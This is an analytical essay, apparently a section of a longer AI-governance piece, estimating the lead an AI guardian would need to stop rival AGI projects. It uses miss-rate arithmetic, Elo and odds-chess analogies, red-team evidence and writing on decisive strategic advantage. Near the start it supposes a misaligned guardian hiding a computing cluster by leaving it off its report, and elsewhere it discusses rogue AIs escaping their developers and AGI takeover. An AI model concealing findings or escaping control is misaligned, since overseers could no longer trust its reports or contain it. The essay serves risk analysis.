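The proof alarmed Yudkowsky. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called it the mathematical result that people had named in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the news to a company announcing that it had produced a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon produce weapons-grade uranium. This is consistent with what he said in 2021, because he fears the process that produced the proof rather than the proof itself.

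A good proof checker will reject a false theorem even if the AI that submitted it is misaligned. A guardian's work is much harder to test, because nobody can run a program to confirm that a country contains no hidden computing clusters. A misaligned guardian can therefore hide a cluster by leaving its address off the list.

Proving theorems could make the world safer, even though it can't directly shut down a rival's data centre. Carlsmith notes that if AI could prove enough of the world's software secure, rogue AIs would find it much harder to escape from their developers or break into other computers. That would raise c_danger.

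## How to estimate the margin a guardian needs

Even a perfectly aligned guardian would be of little use if it kept losing to rivals. Nobody has measured how far ahead it would have to be, but the answer depends on a few quantities, and there is some evidence about each. The numbers of rivals, odds and waiting times in the calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts.

### How often a guardian may fail

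Suppose N rivals try to build a dangerous AGI, and each has the same independent chance q of getting past the guardian. This q is the guardian's miss rate. The chance that the guardian stops all of them is

(1 − q)^N.

A guardian with a miss rate of 1% has a 95% chance of stopping all five of five rivals. With 50 rivals, its chance of stopping them all falls to 61%, and with 500 it is below 1%. To keep that chance at 95%, the guardian needs a miss rate of about 0.1% for 50 rivals and 0.01% for 500.

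N is the total number of projects that start while the guardian is operating. If five start each year, the guardian faces 50 in ten years, so the longer it operates, the lower its miss rate must be. A guardian with a good record might reduce N by discouraging people from starting. If nine out of ten would-be rivals gave up because they expected to lose their chips, 50 rivals would become five, and the acceptable miss rate would be ten times as high.

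The 95% target is a choice. Someone who thinks the first missed AGI would kill everyone may want a 99% chance of stopping all 50 rivals, which requires a miss rate of 0.02%. Someone who thinks the world would probably survive might accept a 50% chance, which allows a miss rate of 1.4%. The two could agree on every fact about AI and still want miss rates that differ by a factor of almost seventy.

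### From a miss rate to a skill gap

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the odds in the stronger player's favour are 10^(d/400) to 1, so a 400-point gap means ten to one, or a 91% chance. (In chess a draw counts as half a win. A guardian has no draws, because a rival that it doesn't stop has got away.)

If a contest between a guardian and a rival worked like this, the gap needed for a miss rate of q would be

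d = 400 × log₁₀((1 − q)/q).

| Rivals | Highest miss rate for a 95% chance overall | Gap needed with one chance at each rival | Gap needed with two independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 800 points | 380 points |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1,200 points | 590 points |
| 500 | 0.01% | 1,600 points | 800 points |

If a guardian gets only one chance to stop each rival, it needs a lead about 400 Elo points larger to face ten times as many rivals, because its odds of beating each one must be ten times better. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives chess ratings of about 1500 for an average club player and about 2800 for the world champion. A guardian facing 50 rivals would need to be nearly as far above each of them as the world champion is above that club player.

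The average gap can be misleading. Suppose 49 rivals are 1,600 points weaker than the guardian and one is only 400 points weaker. The guardian has about a 90% chance of stopping them all, and nearly all the risk comes from the strongest rival. The guardian's owners should therefore measure its margin from the strongest rival they can imagine, including any that works in secret.

### Two chances to catch each rival

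The last column of the table shows why layered defences are attractive. If 50 rivals' projects must each get past two independent checks, and each check misses 3.2% of them, the pair misses only 0.1%. Two checks with a lead of 590 points each are therefore as effective as one with a lead of 1,200.

But the checks have to fail for different reasons. Suppose one check reads electricity meters and the other looks for waste heat in satellite images. If 1% of rivals hide their chips inside factories that already use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, both checks miss them. With a shared blind spot s, and a miss rate m for each check on everyone else, the combined miss rate is

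q = s + (1 − s)m².

With s at 1% and m at 3.2%, q is about 1.1%, and the chance of stopping all 50 rivals falls from 95% to 57%. Even if both checks caught every rival outside the blind spot, that chance would rise only to 61%.

A crude third check would help more. Suppose informants independently expose half of all rivals, including half of those in factories. A 50% success rate amounts to no lead on the Elo scale, but it raises the chance of stopping all 50 rivals from 57% to 76%. The guardian's owners should probably find out which rivals all its methods would miss before paying for a cleverer guardian.

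### Beating the clock

A guardian can win every contest of skill and still arrive too late. To succeed, it needs

detection time + decision time + action time < the rival's window,

where the window runs from the rival's first visible sign to the moment when nobody can stop it.

Suppose a company switches on 2,000 chips in an old warehouse, and the district's power use jumps. The company needs 200 more days to produce an AGI that can copy itself elsewhere. The guardian takes 30 days to notice the jump and trace it, a court takes 45 days to approve a raid, and the police take 14 days to carry it out. The raid is over after 89 days, 111 days before the company would have produced the AGI.

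Now suppose ten people are improving a model that they downloaded. The first visible sign is a burst of rented computing 20 days before they finish. The guardian notices within a day, but the court and the police together need another 59 days, so the raid comes 40 days too late. A more intelligent guardian could save at most one day. A standing order that let the court decide in two days would cut the total from 60 days to 17, and the raid would succeed.

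Detection times also vary. In the warehouse case, the guardian has 141 days to find the project after allowing for the court and the police. If it has the same chance of finding the project each day, and takes 30 days on average, it will miss the deadline slightly less than 1% of the time. That is good enough for five rivals. For 50 rivals the average would have to fall to about 20 days, and for 500 to about 15. So when there is time to spare, a fairly small gain in speed makes up for a large increase in the number of rivals. But if AI made the company's research ten times faster, its 200 days would become 20, and no guardian could succeed until the court sped up too.

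Software companies already lose races of this kind. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had already fixed the flaws and were vulnerable only because they took too long to deliver the fixes.

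### Chess with missing pieces

The Elo calculation combines skill and resources in a single rating, but a guardian may have much more of one than the other. Chess is a good test of how far skill can make up for a shortage of resources, because a strong engine can start with pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match in which the engine Leela played most of its games without a rook. Its human opponents had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money. Leela played quickly, with up to 12 games running at once on a home computer. It won 18 of the 31 games it played without a rook, drew eight and lost five.

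This record is remarkable in chess but would be far too weak for a guardian. If draws count as failures, a guardian that wins 18 of 31 contests has about a 7% chance of stopping five rivals in a row. Counting draws as successes raises the chance to only about 41%.

Leela does better when its opponents have to hurry. Leela Chess Zero (2026) reports on a version that gives up its queen for a knight. It scored over 86% in its first 300 or so blitz games against international masters and a grandmaster. That score corresponds to an Elo gap of about 315 points, which is not enough for a guardian to reliably stop even five rivals, given two independent chances to stop each one.

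The Leela Chess Zero project compared the Jerusalem games with earlier blitz games and estimated that slow play made strong humans about 600 points better against an engine playing without a rook. The figure is rough because the two sets of games had different opponents. If extra time helped people hiding a cluster nearly as much, a rival that could plan for months before anyone noticed might cancel half of a guardian's 1,200-point lead.

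A guardian backed by a government usually has more resources than a cleverer rogue AI, like a chess player with an extra rook. A company's guardian that takes on the world's governments is the side missing a rook. The Jerusalem games are mildly encouraging for the side with more pieces, because the humans who won did so by steering into simple endgames. They still had to play almost perfectly. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with 90% or more. Leela won by keeping the position complicated until its opponents overlooked something. A government facing a cleverer AI would probably do well to use its extra resources to simplify the contest.

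One of the five games in which Leela started without its knights ended in a draw because the computer crashed. That was one game out of 38 in the whole event. If a guardian's equipment failed as often, and a rival escaped each time, the guardian would miss at least 2.6% of rivals however skilful it was. The Elo formula doesn't account for such accidents, so the largest gaps in the table, 1,200 and 1,600 points, are the least believable.

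Online games are weaker evidence than the Jerusalem match. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post that sorts online results by handicap and rating, cautions that the results are probably biased in the engine's favour, and a single user supplied more than a thousand of the games. Chess also differs from guarding in two large ways. Both players can see the whole board, so neither has to search for hidden pieces, and neither can invent a new kind of piece. Invention may be where a strongly superhuman guardian would gain most.

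### War games and red teams

A government could run a better test by paying a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to set up a secret project with a real cluster somewhere in the country. It could then see whether its inspectors found the project and how long they took. RAND's scripted *Infinite Potential* games could not measure this.

Red teams can expose a bad guard quickly. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had smuggled mock explosives and banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That success rate puts the screeners about 540 Elo points behind the testers.

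Certifying a good guardian is much harder. To be 95% confident that a guardian's miss rate is below 1%, a government would need about 300 exercises in a row without a miss. For a miss rate of 0.1% it would need about 3,000, and for 0.01% about 30,000. It could run that many in a simulation, but the simulated rivals would use only the hiding places that somebody had thought to program. Ten real exercises might be enough, though, to show whether a court usually takes two days or 45.

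War games may be most useful for finding shared blind spots. In the Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the red team, the weaker side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the other side could not intercept them, and destroyed much of the simulated American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers then refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. One game is weak evidence of the odds of winning a real war, but this one exposed a weakness the stronger side had not planned for. A government that tested its guardian this way would have to accept the result when the red team won.

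### What a lead on a benchmark is worth

The lead of the best AI models is easy to look up, but it can't replace the estimate above. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The true lead may be longer, because labs may have had private models at these levels before they released anything.

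The measured lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at roughly eight to ten months on tests with private questions but four to six on public ones. Developers can train their models to do well on a public test, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* notes some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, public tests underestimate the gap. For hacking, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. That lag is the most relevant one for a guardian that works by breaking into networks.

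Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. At that rate, the eight-point lead that closed models had over open ones in May would let the closed models complete tasks about three times as long, which would help a guardian with a long investigation.

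The guardian's lead on Epoch AI's index does not give the odds that it would win, although both the index and Elo ratings use an S-shaped curve to turn a difference in points into a probability. The Elo curve always has the same steepness, so a 400-point lead always means odds of ten to one. On Epoch AI's index, the steepness varies by benchmark.

Suppose a rival's model gets half the questions right on each of two invented benchmarks. On the first, each index point multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.1, so a guardian's model with an eight-point lead would get 68% right, which corresponds to an Elo gap of about 130 points. On the second, each point multiplies the odds by 1.6, so the same lead would bring the guardian's model to 98%, a gap of about 650. To convert the eight points into a margin, somebody would have to measure how much each index point raises the odds of finding hidden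 clusters.

Even that would compare how two models do on the same test, not how they do against each other. How often the better side wins also depends on how much luck the contest involves. A modest difference in ability decides most tennis matches, but a weaker football team can win with one lucky goal. Searching a country for a rival project hidden in a basement may involve more luck, as football does.

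Benchmarks also don't measure the resources each side has besides its models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. If each government could use all of its country's chips to run the same model, an American guardian could run about seven times as many copies as a Chinese rival. The lead also has to be maintained, since open-weight models that are 93 days behind a guardian will catch up in about three months if its owners stop improving it and the open-weight models keep up their pace.

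### How large a lead is decisive

People who worry about conquest have asked a similar question for longer. *Against racing to AGI* quotes Bostrom's definition of a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Anyone who had it could stop every rival by force, so it is an upper bound on what a guardian needs, as is the ability to burn all the GPUs. The definition contains no number, and *AI governance to avoid extinction* lists the level of intelligence required as an open research question.

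In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to estimate how large a lead an AGI project would need to be able to conquer the world. He imagined that the project might instead use this advantage to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. He applied Elo ratings to countries at war, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world had been in 1910. He thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough.

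The shorter figure is about 110 days, close to the 93 days Raschka measured. But it assumes the fastest pace Kokotajlo considered, and he admits he is no historian. A 400-point lead would also give a guardian only a 62% chance of stopping five rivals in a row. However, Kokotajlo was comparing one country with the whole world at once, whereas a guardian might face its rivals one at a time.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains a serious flaw he found in his earlier argument. He had assumed that a leading project could stay a few years ahead while everything sped up. Suppose the project is three years ahead when its competitors find 100 ideas a year, so it has 300 ideas they lack. Once they find 1,000 a year, those 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas, which is difficult if most of what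 it learns comes from published work. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo still thought that a single company might manage it if it did about 30% of the important research when the acceleration began. A commenter suggested using economic power as an upper bound, since an AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably win by brute force. Kokotajlo preferred to list the skills that could give someone enough power and find a measure for each. Separate measures would also suit a guardian better, because it could have a large margin at hacking and none at recognising a new training method.

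Whether a lead grows or shrinks may matter more than its present size. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), simulated two competing economies under thousands of assumptions. In some runs, the follower imitated the leader and caught up. In others, the leader used the data and profits from its early use of AI to get better AI and more chips, and a modest lead became overwhelming even without AI that improved itself. The follower could do much more to counter this early than late. The model assumes that nobody loses control of an AGI. It also describes economies competing in the open, so it applies to a guardian's contest with another great power but hardly at all to its search for small secret projects.

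Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI improves itself very quickly, because a few months could then separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough note, gives two people's guesses at the chance that any country will gain a decisive advantage. One put it at 90% if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 75% if that takes until 2035, and 60% if it takes until 2045. The other's figures for the United States and China add up to 95%, 85% and 85%. These guesses don't cover how large a lead the winner would have, and the winner might not be the country with the guardian.

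A lead in intelligence may not be enough to stop a nuclear power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a military advantage is decisive only if it undermines the other side's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Even if a guardian were 1,600 points better than a rival state at finding and hacking data centres, fear of retaliation might still keep its owners from using it.

A rival, however, needs much less than a decisive advantage to cause a catastrophe. The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala has called this lower level, which is not enough to rule the world, a "major strategic advantage". The guardian therefore has less time to act. If the AGI in the warehouse became able to release a deadly pathogen on day 80, a guardian that needed 89 days to stop the project would be nine days late, even though the AGI was still months away from being able to escape.
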